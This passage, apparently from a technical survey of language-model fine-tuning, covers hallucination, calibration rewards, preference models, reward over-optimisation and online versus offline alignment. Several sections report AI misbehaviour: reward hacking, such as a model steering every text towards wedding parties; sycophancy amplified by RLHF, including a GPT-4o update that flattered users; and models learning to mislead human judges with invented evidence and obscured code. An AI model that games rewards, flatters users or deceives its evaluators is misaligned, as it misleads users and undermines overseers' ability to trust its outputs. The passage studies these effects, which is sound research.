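This was still SFT, so Goldberg's conclusion holds only in his broad sense of RL. But the researchers had to sample the model's own answers and check them before they could write the new labels. The labels also reflect what the model knew before fine-tuning, so they become outdated if training changes what it knows.

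Later studies, summarized in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), point to two mechanisms. Kang and colleagues found in 2024 that when a fine-tuned model gets an unfamiliar question, it mimics the responses to unfamiliar examples in its training data, which is close to what Schulman predicted. Sun and colleagues found in 2025 that learning a new fact makes the words of its answer more probable even in unrelated contexts, so some errors may be newly learned names appearing in the wrong place.

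Gekhman and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Lin and colleagues trained one model on text that a pretrained model had written from memory, and another on text written with the help of retrieved documents. The second model was less factual, even though retrieval is supposed to make text more accurate. This is probably because the documents contained facts the model didn't know.

A reader of Goldberg's post pointed out that OpenAI's InstructGPT results seemed to contradict the argument, since the SFT models hallucinated less than both the pretrained and RLHF models. Another reader replied that SFT's advantage over RLHF appeared only at the largest model size. Either way, RL can be expected to reduce hallucination only if the reward penalizes it, and InstructGPT's reward came from human preferences.

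### Errors that begin in pretraining

SFT can't be the only source of guessing, because pretrained models do it too. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. (DeepSeek-V3 had gone beyond pretraining, but Kalai and colleagues trace such errors back to that stage.)

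People who write down someone's birthday usually know it, so the words "her birthday is" usually come before a date. A model with no information about the person gets the best likelihood by giving each of the 365 dates an equal probability. These probabilities are calibrated, meaning they match how often each date is correct. But sampling from them gives the reader one definite date, which is wrong 364 times out of 365.

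On the podcast Talk RL, Schulman said that likelihood training strongly encourages this kind of calibration for individual tokens. He inferred that models have the information needed to detect their own uncertainty, and that the practical difficulty is getting them to express it.

Kalai and colleagues prove a general connection between a pretrained model's errors and the difficulty of telling true statements from false ones. Their proof turns the model into a classifier, which accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. If the training text contains no errors, then

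$$\mathrm{err} \ge 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{class}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

Here $\mathrm{err}$ is the share of the model's outputs that are false, $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{class}}$ is the classifier's error rate on an even mixture of valid statements and random false ones, $|\mathcal{V}|$ and $|\mathcal{E}|$ are the numbers of possible valid and false statements, and $\delta$ measures how badly calibrated the model is. For birthdays, false statements vastly outnumber valid ones, so if the classifier is wrong 40% of the time and the model is well calibrated, at least about 80% of the model's statements are false.

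The bound is easier to interpret for facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This uses an estimate due to Alan Turing, in which the share of observations seen only once indicates how much remains unseen. Experiments are consistent with this. *PhantomBench* (2026) cites several studies in which models fabricated more about concepts rarer in their pretraining data, and reports that models treat invented concepts much like rare ones.

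Kalai and colleagues don't conclude that hallucination is unavoidable. A program with a table of answers could reply "I don't know" to everything else and never be wrong. But it would model ordinary text poorly, so likelihood training on that text doesn't produce such a program. Later training has to move the model away from the text distribution to stop the guessing.

### Rewards and tests that encourage guessing

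Much of the later training encourages guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth gives partial credit, though an answer containing hallucinations may still score higher than "I don't know". Developers who optimize for such tests apply no penalty for wrong answers, so a model that guesses when unsure will outscore an otherwise identical one that admits its uncertainty.

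Human judges can have a similar effect. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), they often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, and reward models learn this preference. RL can also damage calibration. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after RL. Still, Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF and DPO have reduced some falsehoods, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Models copy these errors from people rather than producing them by guessing at facts they lack.

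Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold $t$ in each test question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, which is the earlier formula solved for the penalty. They want established benchmarks to adopt this rule because a separate hallucination test would have little influence while many other tests reward guessing.

### Changing the reward

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, trained models with the rewards from the two-model example: 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. They compared this with binary RL, which gave −1 for abstentions as well as wrong answers. Only differences in reward matter to the algorithm they used, GRPO, so binary RL has the same effect as a penalty of zero. For Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta, the average results on four sets of factual questions were:

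| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompting only | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| SFT on correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| SFT with "I don't know" for unknown facts | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Binary RL | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

SFT on correct answers and binary RL both eliminated abstention and increased the number of wrong answers. Changing only the reward cut wrong answers from 63.3% to 20.5%, but also reduced right answers by 5.7 percentage points. By these averages, binary RL would be better only if the harm of a wrong answer were less than about 0.13 times the benefit of a right one.

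The comparison between TruthRL and SFT with "I don't know" is less controlled, because the two methods used different thresholds for abstaining as well as different kinds of training. For SFT, Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each question and counted the fact as unknown only if all of them were wrong, so a question that the model got right even once kept its answer as the target. TruthRL's reward, by contrast, favours abstaining below 50% confidence. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, this version of SFT gave slightly fewer wrong answers than TruthRL (11.3% against 12.9%), but also far fewer right ones (9.8% against 18.6%).

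The reward still affected the Llama model's answers when it could use retrieved documents. Binary RL gave 52.2% right and 47.7% wrong answers, while TruthRL gave 44.4% right and 18.8% wrong.

A developer can also reward the model for stating its confidence accurately. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to write an answer followed by a number $q$ between 0 and 1, its confidence that the answer is right. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), uses the reward

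$$r = a - (q-a)^2$$

where $a$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence earns −0.81, and one given with 10% confidence earns −0.01.

If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence $q$ equals $p$. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Not every measure of calibration has both properties. If the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome replaced the squared term, an honest answer with a 20% chance of being right would receive about −0.30 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would receive 0.

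Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the necessary paragraphs. They measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error on six other datasets |
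|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| RL for correct answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Ordinary RL reduced the calibration error on HotpotQA but increased it on the other datasets. In both cases the error equals the share of wrong answers, as one would expect from a model whose stated confidence is nearly always 100%. Damani and colleagues also trained a second model to predict which of the ordinary RL model's answers were right. The second model's calibration error was 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the other datasets, close to RLCR's. This supports Schulman's view that much of the information about uncertainty is available but ordinary training doesn't bring it out.

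## What comparisons between outputs teach, and where they mislead

TruthRL and RLCR could reward right answers because every question had a known answer. Summaries, advice and pictures have no known answer to be checked against, so developers show people two or more outputs and ask which is better.

### A prescription with one wrong token

Suppose a model turns doctors' letters into short instructions for patients. It writes two versions of an instruction that differ in one token. One says to take a 5 mg tablet every evening, and the other says 50 mg. A pharmacist would reject the second, however well it reads.

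Likelihood training treats the dose in a demonstration as one token among many. Suppose the demonstration contains "5" and "tablet", and the model gives each a probability of 0.9, with the remaining 0.1 on "50" in the first case and "pill" in the second. Eliminating either alternative lowers the loss by 0.105 nats. Stiennon and colleagues give as one reason to train on preferences that likelihood doesn't distinguish between making up a fact and choosing the wrong synonym. RL with a reward of 1 for the right dose and 0 for the wrong one makes "50" less likely and, on average, doesn't change the probabilities of "tablet" and "pill".

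A model that could match its data perfectly would also learn the right dose from demonstrations. The difference matters when a model can't get everything right and training has to favour some improvements over others.

A comparison also identifies an output as worse, which a dataset of good examples never does. It can mark a human-written text as the worse one, whereas supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of every demonstration, including the careless ones. And people can often judge work they couldn't have produced, such as a good short story.

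A comparison has only two possible results, so it conveys at most 1 bit of information. At 2 bits per token, a forty-token demonstration conveys 80 bits. Comparisons are therefore a slow way to teach a model to write, and developers normally use them on models that can already write reasonably well.

### From choices to scores

RL needs a number for each output, but people rate inconsistently. In Yang's earthquake example, one summary is accurate, one is about the weather, and a third wrongly reports "massive damage". One person might rate the third summary 3.2 and another 6.6, but they can more easily agree that it is worse than the accurate one and better than the one about the weather.

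The usual way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952. It gives each output a score $r$ and assumes that the probability of a person preferring $y$ to $y'$ depends only on the difference:

$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

Two outputs with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. The higher-scoring output has a 73% chance if the scores differ by 1, and an 88% chance if they differ by 2. Adding the same constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between scores are meaningful.

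A reward model is usually a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer that outputs one number. For each pair, with $y_w$ the winner and $y_l$ the loser, training lowers the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

If the reward model scores the winner 1 point higher than the loser, the loss is 0.31 nats. If it scores the winner 1 point lower, the loss is 1.31 nats, and the gradient on the score difference is 2.7 times as large. Like SFT, reward model training maximizes likelihood on a fixed dataset, but the model learns to predict which output a person preferred instead of the next token.

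The scores reflect how consistently people choose, which isn't quite the same as how much they care. If 99 people in 100 prefer a summary with the right dose to one with the wrong dose, the two scores differ by ln 99, or about 4.6. If 99 in 100 also prefer a clean summary to one with a typo, those scores differ by the same amount. To show which fault matters more, the data must include comparisons between a summary with a typo and one with the wrong dose. If 99 in 100 then prefer the summary with the typo, and all three kinds of pair are equally common, the best-fitting scores put the summary with the typo 3.9 below the clean one and the summary with the wrong dose 7.8 below the clean one.

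### Summaries in 2020

Stiennon and colleagues measured the effect of RLHF on their summaries by asking labelers to choose between each model's summaries and the ones written by the original Reddit posters. Labelers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with feedback 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an SFT model ten times as large. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with feedback did better still, partly because it wrote longer summaries. Adjusting for length lowered its win rate by about 5 percentage points, to about 65%, and length explained about a third of its lead over the SFT model of the same size.

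Stiennon and colleagues also tested directly whether likelihood contains the same information as preferences. For pairs of summaries written by their feedback-trained models, they checked how often labelers preferred the one to which the SFT model gave the higher probability. Labelers preferred it half the time or less, while the reward models picked the labelers' choice 62% of the time. Larger SFT models didn't reliably do better.

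The larger reward model was also sensitive to small but decisive changes, like the one in the prescription. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. But it was biased towards longer summaries. When someone had improved a summary by shortening it, the model scored the improved version higher 62.6% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76.4% of the time.

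The experiment doesn't show that comparisons are a better use of labelers' time than demonstrations. The SFT models learned from summaries Reddit users wrote for their own posts, while the feedback came from trained labelers who spent thousands of hours on it. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that they could not afford to train a control SFT model on an equivalent amount of high-quality demonstrations.

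### Instructions in 2022

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method from summaries to almost anything customers asked OpenAI's models to do. They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote demonstrations for SFT and ranked model outputs for the reward model. The SFT set had about 13,000 prompts and the reward-model set 33,000. The RL set had 31,000 prompts and no human labels. Each ranking covered four to nine outputs, and a ranking of nine produced 36 comparisons.

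In the best-known comparison, labelers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. But InstructGPT had gone through both SFT and RL, while GPT-3 had gone through neither, so the result doesn't show what RL added.

The results for the largest models help to separate the two:

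| 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT against | InstructGPT's win rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with examples in the prompt | 71% |
| The SFT model | 73.4% |

The last row shows the contribution of RL. The Bradley–Terry formula gives a rough estimate of what SFT had already added. InstructGPT's 85% win rate over GPT-3 corresponds to a score difference of 1.73, and its 73.4% win rate over the SFT model corresponds to 1.01. That leaves 0.72 for SFT, or a 67% win rate over GPT-3. However, the formula doesn't fit these data well. It predicts that InstructGPT would beat a model fine-tuned on FLAN, a collection of public language tasks, 87% of the time, but the actual figure was 78%. We can safely conclude only that both stages brought substantial improvements.

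The SFT stage is also evidence that likelihood and preference can diverge. After one pass through the demonstrations, the models began to assign lower likelihood to unseen demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues still trained for 16 passes because further training improved both the reward model's scores and human ratings.

### Preferences between images

Comparisons suit images because most people can choose between two pictures, though few can paint one. Most image generators are diffusion models or the closely related flow-matching models. Both turn random noise into a picture over many small steps.

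One approach adapts DPO, which takes the reward from the earlier formula for the optimal policy, $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$, and puts it into the Bradley–Terry model. The term with $Z$ is the same for both outputs in a pair, so it cancels, and the reward-model loss becomes a loss on the policy itself:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad h_\theta(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

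For a diffusion model, these probabilities are hard to compute because many paths from noise can lead to the same picture. Diffusion-DPO, which the textbook *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) credits to Wallace and colleagues, replaces the exact loss with an upper bound that training can handle one step at a time. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) describes how the method adds noise to both pictures and has the model and a frozen copy of it each predict that noise. The loss falls if the model's predictions improve on the copy's by more for the preferred picture than for the rejected one.

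The other approach uses online RL. A flow-matching model normally follows a fixed path from a given starting noise, but RL requires trying different outcomes. *Flow-GRPO* (2025) adds randomness at each step without changing the overall distribution of pictures, then applies GRPO to groups of pictures made from the same prompt. The method raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's accuracy from 63% to 95% on GenEval, which tests whether a picture has the requested objects, numbers, colours and positions.

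The method has since spread to video, speech and 3D models, according to *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026). *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026) listed TempFlow-GRPO, a variant of the method, as having the best GenEval score, 97%. It needed 3,800 training steps, compared with 5,600 for the original.

These scores are impressive, but they are weak evidence of human preferences. An object detector grades GenEval automatically, so training on it is RL with a verifiable reward. A picture can match a prompt for exactly three red apples and still be ugly. *Flow-GRPO* reports no noticeable loss of image quality, but later variants such as GRPO-Guard were designed to prevent over-optimisation.

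### When the score rises and quality falls

Over-optimisation occurs when training keeps raising the reward model's score but the outputs get worse. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a GPT model, trained to maximise a score for positive sentiment, that learned to steer every text towards a wedding party, whatever the prompt, because descriptions of wedding parties scored very highly. In a less obvious case, Stiennon and colleagues found that light optimisation improved their summaries, but with heavy optimisation the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with labelers' preferences.

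Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) were the first to measure the effect carefully, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels are expensive, they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They labeled 100,000 pairs of outputs with it and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. They then optimized a policy against a proxy and tracked how the gold model scored the policy's outputs.

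They did this with RL and with best-of-n sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one, the gold scores closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the results, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty strength. Both curves rise, peak and then fall. Larger proxies and more comparisons led to better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. A larger policy didn't over-optimise more. The KL penalty only had the same effect as stopping training earlier, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

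Part of the explanation is selection bias. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus random error, and the two vary equally. An output that scores 2 points above average is then only 1 point better on average, because choosing high scores also favours outputs whose errors happen to be positive. But if the errors follow a bell curve, this effect only slows the gains and can't reverse them. Gao and colleagues conclude that the decline must have another cause. One possibility is that optimisation leads to outputs unlike any in the comparisons, where the proxy's errors are larger.

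Removing the separate reward model doesn't prevent over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which used GPT-4's judgments in place of human ones, found that DPO and similar methods follow the same curve as RL. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length didn't prevent over-optimisation either, and may have made it worse.

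More comparisons help, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a limit on the improvement by treating the quality of each possible output as a random draw from a bell curve. In this model, $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ outputs and give no information about any others, so the most the policy can do is find the best of those. The best of 100 draws averages 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 averages only about 3.9. The greatest possible improvement therefore grows with the square root of the logarithm of $M$.

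Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score. By that formula, another improvement as large as the one from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would take about 1.2 billion. The plain logarithm fitted almost as well, at 99.0%, but puts the number at 150 million. The researchers didn't use human labels, and they selected or reweighted samples from a fixed model instead of training a policy, so the exact figures may not carry over to RLHF.

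### How a slight preference becomes a strong habit

Even a perfect reward model would reproduce the tastes of the judges it learned from, and RL can exaggerate them. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of one answer over another by $e^{(r_1 - r_2)/\beta}$. If the rewards are Bradley–Terry scores, this factor is the judges' odds of preferring the first answer, raised to the power of $1/\beta$.

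Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 30% of the time and corrects it otherwise, and 55% of judges prefer the answer that agrees. With a β of 0.1, optimisation multiplies the odds of agreeing by (55/45)<sup>10</sup>, or about 7.4, so the optimised model agrees 76% of the time.

Researchers use the term sycophancy for this tendency to endorse what a user believes or wants to hear. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use the same formula to show that optimisation increases sycophancy only if, among the answers the original model writes, those that agree with the user tend to have higher rewards. Optimisation has almost no effect on sycophancy if the original model nearly always gives the same kind of answer.

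To find out how often this condition holds, they took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's own answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on 30% to 40% of the prompts. As $n$ increased, best-of-$n$ sampling made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others. So feedback training can increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on the reward.

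In principle, a developer could subtract just enough from the score of agreeing answers, 0.2 points in the example, to keep them at their original frequency. This requires a program that detects agreement reliably, and training may exploit that program's mistakes too.

Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer. A large-scale case came in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after completing its release.

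The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Because several changes may have contributed, the update is not a clean test of Shapira and colleagues' suspicion.

OpenAI's checks failed for a related reason. Its trial with a small group of users looked good, but such trials also measured thumbs-up ratings and users' preferences, so the bias in the training signal affected the test too. Some expert testers had reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' doubts. It later described this decision as "the wrong call".

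Honest disagreement between judges leads to a similar distortion. Ouyang and colleagues' labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and Stiennon and colleagues, judging summaries themselves, agreed 73% of the time. Suppose 60% of people prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones, and the original model writes both equally often. With a β of 0.1, the optimised model writes a long answer less than 2% of the time. This matters more as the number of users grows. OpenAI notes in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the withdrawal, that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users and that no single default could suit them all.

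### Errors that judges miss

Preference training depends on people being able to tell good work from bad, but they may also prefer an answer because its faults are hard to spot. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training can make faults harder to spot without anyone intending it. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. They then paid people to judge outputs from before and after RL, allowing three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

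| Task and reward | Change in judges' approval | Wrong outputs approved before RL | Wrong outputs approved after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on judgments of similar answers | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |

In both cases, the share of correct answers barely changed. It also barely changed for programs, while approval rose by 14.3 points and the judges' overall error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The models had learned to support wrong answers with selected or invented evidence. Their programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually check for.

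In the programming experiment, Wen and colleagues lacked enough human judgments to train a reward model, so they instead rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, which is roughly how their judges evaluated programs. The time limits also made judging harder than it would be for a careful reviewer. Still, the researchers didn't ask the models to mislead anyone, either in the prompts or through the rewards.

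The 50 mg prescription is easy to reject only if the judge reads the doctor's letter. A hurried judge might choose it over a correct but clumsy version, and RL would then reinforce the wrong dose.

### The same faults in demonstrations

Fixed demonstrations have the same human faults as comparisons. A writer who misreads the letter will put 50 mg in the demonstration, and SFT will train the model to repeat the mistake. Writers can also flatter the reader, disagree about style or miss their own errors.

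SFT doesn't exaggerate these faults, at least in theory. If 55% of demonstrations agree with a user's false belief, a model that matches them will agree 55% of the time, not 76%. A style used by 40% of the writers will keep its 40% share. This protection disappears if the developer always takes the model's most probable output, because the model then always does what most of the demonstrations did. Errors in demonstrations are also less likely to be the kind that judges miss, because nobody has searched through thousands of attempts for the ones that win approval.

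Ordinary SFT can overfit its examples, but it has no learned score to exploit, so it doesn't over-optimise in Gao and colleagues' sense. However, using a reward model to choose the demonstrations can reintroduce over-optimisation, since this is best-of-n sampling followed by imitation. DPO also trains on a fixed dataset, but it over-optimises because it learns an implicit score from a limited number of comparisons.

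## Fixed preference data versus freshly sampled outputs

RLHF and DPO can start from the same dataset of human comparisons. RLHF fits a reward model to the dataset, then samples new outputs from the policy and scores them with the reward model. DPO fits the policy directly to the dataset without sampling new outputs. Comparing the two methods shows what fresh outputs add when the human judgments stay the same.

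### How DPO does without a reward model

As in the version for image models, DPO expresses the reward through the policy's own probabilities and puts it into the Bradley–Terry model. Apart from a term that cancels in comparisons, the reward of an output is $\hat r_\theta(y) = \beta \log(\pi_\theta(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y))$. Researchers call this the implicit reward, and every policy is optimal for its own. DPO adjusts the policy until its implicit rewards predict the judges' choices. For a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$, each update moves the parameters along

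$$\beta\, \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(y_l) - \hat r_\theta(y_w)\big)\, \big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l)\big]$$

This is the same gradient as in SFT and RL, with a positive weight on the winner and an equal negative weight on the loser. The weight is $\beta/2$ at the start, when the policy equals the reference model, and shrinks as the policy's odds of the winner over the loser grow. If 75% of judges prefer one answer and β is 0.1, the gradients from judgments for and against that answer cancel when its odds over the other have grown by a factor of 3<sup>10</sup>, or about 59,000. If the dataset contains only one judgment of the pair, there is no opposing gradient, so the loss keeps falling as the odds grow.

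### An argument that sampling adds nothing

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out that RLHF's extra steps ought to be useless. The reward model learns what people prefer from a fixed dataset, and nobody looks at the new outputs it scores. By the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, processing data can't add information about its source, so fitting a reward model can only lose some.

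They also prove that, under idealized conditions, the two routes lead to the same policy. Suppose the reward models and policies are equally expressive, so that each reward model's scores match the log-probabilities of some policy, and the reverse. For simplicity, set β to 1 and replace the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy $H(\pi)$. The proof then goes as follows:

1. Offline fitting uses $\log \pi(y)$ as the score of each output and finds the policy $\hat\pi$ that makes the judges' choices most likely.
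2. Reward-model training maximizes the same likelihood over the same set of possible scores, so it finds $\hat r = \log \hat\pi$.
3. RL maximizes $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\hat r(y)] + H(\pi)$. Substituting for $\hat r$ turns this into $-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi)$, which is largest at $\pi = \hat\pi$.

If both kinds of training reach their exact optimum, RL ends at the same policy as offline fitting, however many comparisons there are and whichever outputs they contain. A similar proof shows that, with a reference model, RLHF and DPO produce the same policy if the policy can represent the optimum.

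Swamy and colleagues give another case in which sampling doesn't help. A method called SPIN treats each human demonstration as the winner and the model's own current answer as the loser. In a simplified version, the average update is exactly the SFT update, because the terms from the model's own answers average to zero. Subtracting a baseline in RL leaves the average update unchanged for the same reason.

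### The same comparisons with and without sampling

In practice, sampling helped. Swamy and colleagues trained open language models from the Pythia family, with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters, to summarize Reddit posts using about 93,000 human comparisons. Each policy and its reward model started from the same SFT model, and the reward model added only one layer, which turned its output into a number.

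The researchers trained both the offline and online policies with DPO. The offline policy learned from the human preference pairs. The online policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the policy on the best and worst. All other settings were the same. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online policies clearly beat the offline ones. When they varied the number of human comparisons, the online policy's win rate stayed 10 to 12 percentage points higher.

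Both policies took the same number of steps, so more training doesn't explain the difference. A round of online DPO also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, even though the reward model used in the online round was trained on the same comparisons.

This experiment is "online" only in a weak sense, because each run sampled one batch of outputs from its starting policy and trained on that batch without renewing it. The comparison therefore changes the source of the outputs and their labels, but it provides little evidence about the effect of renewing them during training.

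### Where the advantage might come from

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) found a similar advantage for online training on four preference datasets. They used IPO, a relative of DPO that aims for a fixed difference between the log-probability ratios of the preferred and rejected responses. At the same KL divergence from the SFT model, online policies generally did better, and their peak performance was higher on all four datasets. The researchers tried many settings for the offline method and only one for the online method, so tuning is unlikely to explain the result.

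Tang and colleagues tested whether offline training did worse than online training because its data lacked variety or good answers, because of its loss function, or because the models were too small. None of these convincingly explained the gap. The offline policies were better than the online ones at recognizing which of two answers judges preferred, but they wrote worse answers. Offline training reliably improved when its data came from a source close to the starting policy. Tang and colleagues concluded that on-policy sampling is fundamentally important.

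Swamy and colleagues object that this doesn't identify a mechanism. The labels on the new samples still come from a reward model trained on the old data, and in principle one could compute the optimal policy from that reward model without any sampling.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, do propose a mechanism, based on which outputs the data cover. Suppose the reference model gives answers A and B a probability of 0.49 each and answer C 0.02, and the file only compares A with B. These two policies have the same DPO loss, because both make A nine times as likely as B:

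| | A | B | C | KL divergence from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | 0.882 | 0.098 | 0.02 | 0.36 nats |
| Second policy | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 3.23 nats |

A fixed preference dataset can't show whether a response missing from it is any good. RLHF measures the KL penalty on the policy's own outputs, so the penalty reflects any shift toward such responses. Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs data covering everything any policy might write, whereas RLHF needs coverage only of policies close to the reference model.

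The second policy also shows a known oddity of DPO, which can make both answers in a pair less likely. Song and colleagues say this is desirable if the model has correctly generalized to a better answer outside the data, but that DPO can also make a worse one more likely. To address this, they propose HyPO, which adds a KL penalty measured on the model's own unlabeled samples. HyPO outperformed DPO at summarizing Reddit posts.

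Swamy and colleagues accept that coverage matters but doubt that it explains the whole gap between online and offline methods. Adding a regularization penalty to DPO doesn't fully close that gap, and in their own experiment the online and offline policies used the same form of regularization.

They tested three further explanations. One is that redundant samples make it easier to find a good policy, just as extra filled-in squares make a sudoku easier even when it already has only one solution. But nearly tripling the number of online training prompts barely changed the win rate.

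Another possible explanation is that reward models make better use of varied data than policies do. To test this, the researchers replaced the human comparisons, which covered summaries from many sources, with pairs written only by the SFT model and labeled by GPT-4o. With this data, online DPO starting from the SFT model did no better than offline DPO. This fits Tang and colleagues' finding, since the offline data already came from the starting policy. But online DPO still improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, so varied data can't be the full explanation.

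Tajwar and colleagues argued in 2024 that online training has an advantage when the reward model's highest-scoring outputs lie outside the preference data. Their argument seems to assume that reward models generalize better than policies. Swamy and colleagues compared a separate reward model with the implicit reward from DPO and with a policy's plain log-probabilities used as scores. The separate model was best at picking good summaries from new samples, and DPO's implicit reward was worst. The order was the same on held-out pairs from the original data, so the separate model was already better on familiar outputs.

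### Easier to judge than to write

Swamy and colleagues' own explanation is that learning to judge outputs can be easier than learning to generate them, a difference called the generation-verification gap. For example, it is easier to check that a route through a maze reaches the exit without crossing a wall than to work out which way to turn at every junction.

The equivalence theorem doesn't account for this because it assumes that training always finds the best fit among all policies or reward models. With limited data, neural networks tend to learn simple functions more easily than complicated ones. If a simple reward model fits the comparisons, training can find it, and RL then has to search only the policies that are optimal for simple reward models, while offline fitting has to search all policies.

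DPO's formula converts any policy into a reward and any reward into a policy, but the second conversion is much harder. Getting a reward from a policy takes a logarithm, while getting a policy from a reward requires knowing, at every token, how good all the possible continuations would be, which is the problem RL exists to solve. A DPO policy has to represent this information in its next-token probabilities, even though its training task looks like judging responses.

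Swamy and colleagues found some evidence that summaries are easier to judge than to write. A reward model much smaller than the policy was almost as good at picking the best summary as one of the same size, and a much larger one was no better.

Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, ran a more direct test by training a policy with an implicit reward and a separate preference model on randomly flipped preference labels. The policy memorized the random labels completely, but the preference model stayed at chance. The preference model seems to have been able to learn a much narrower range of functions, although both models had the same underlying network.

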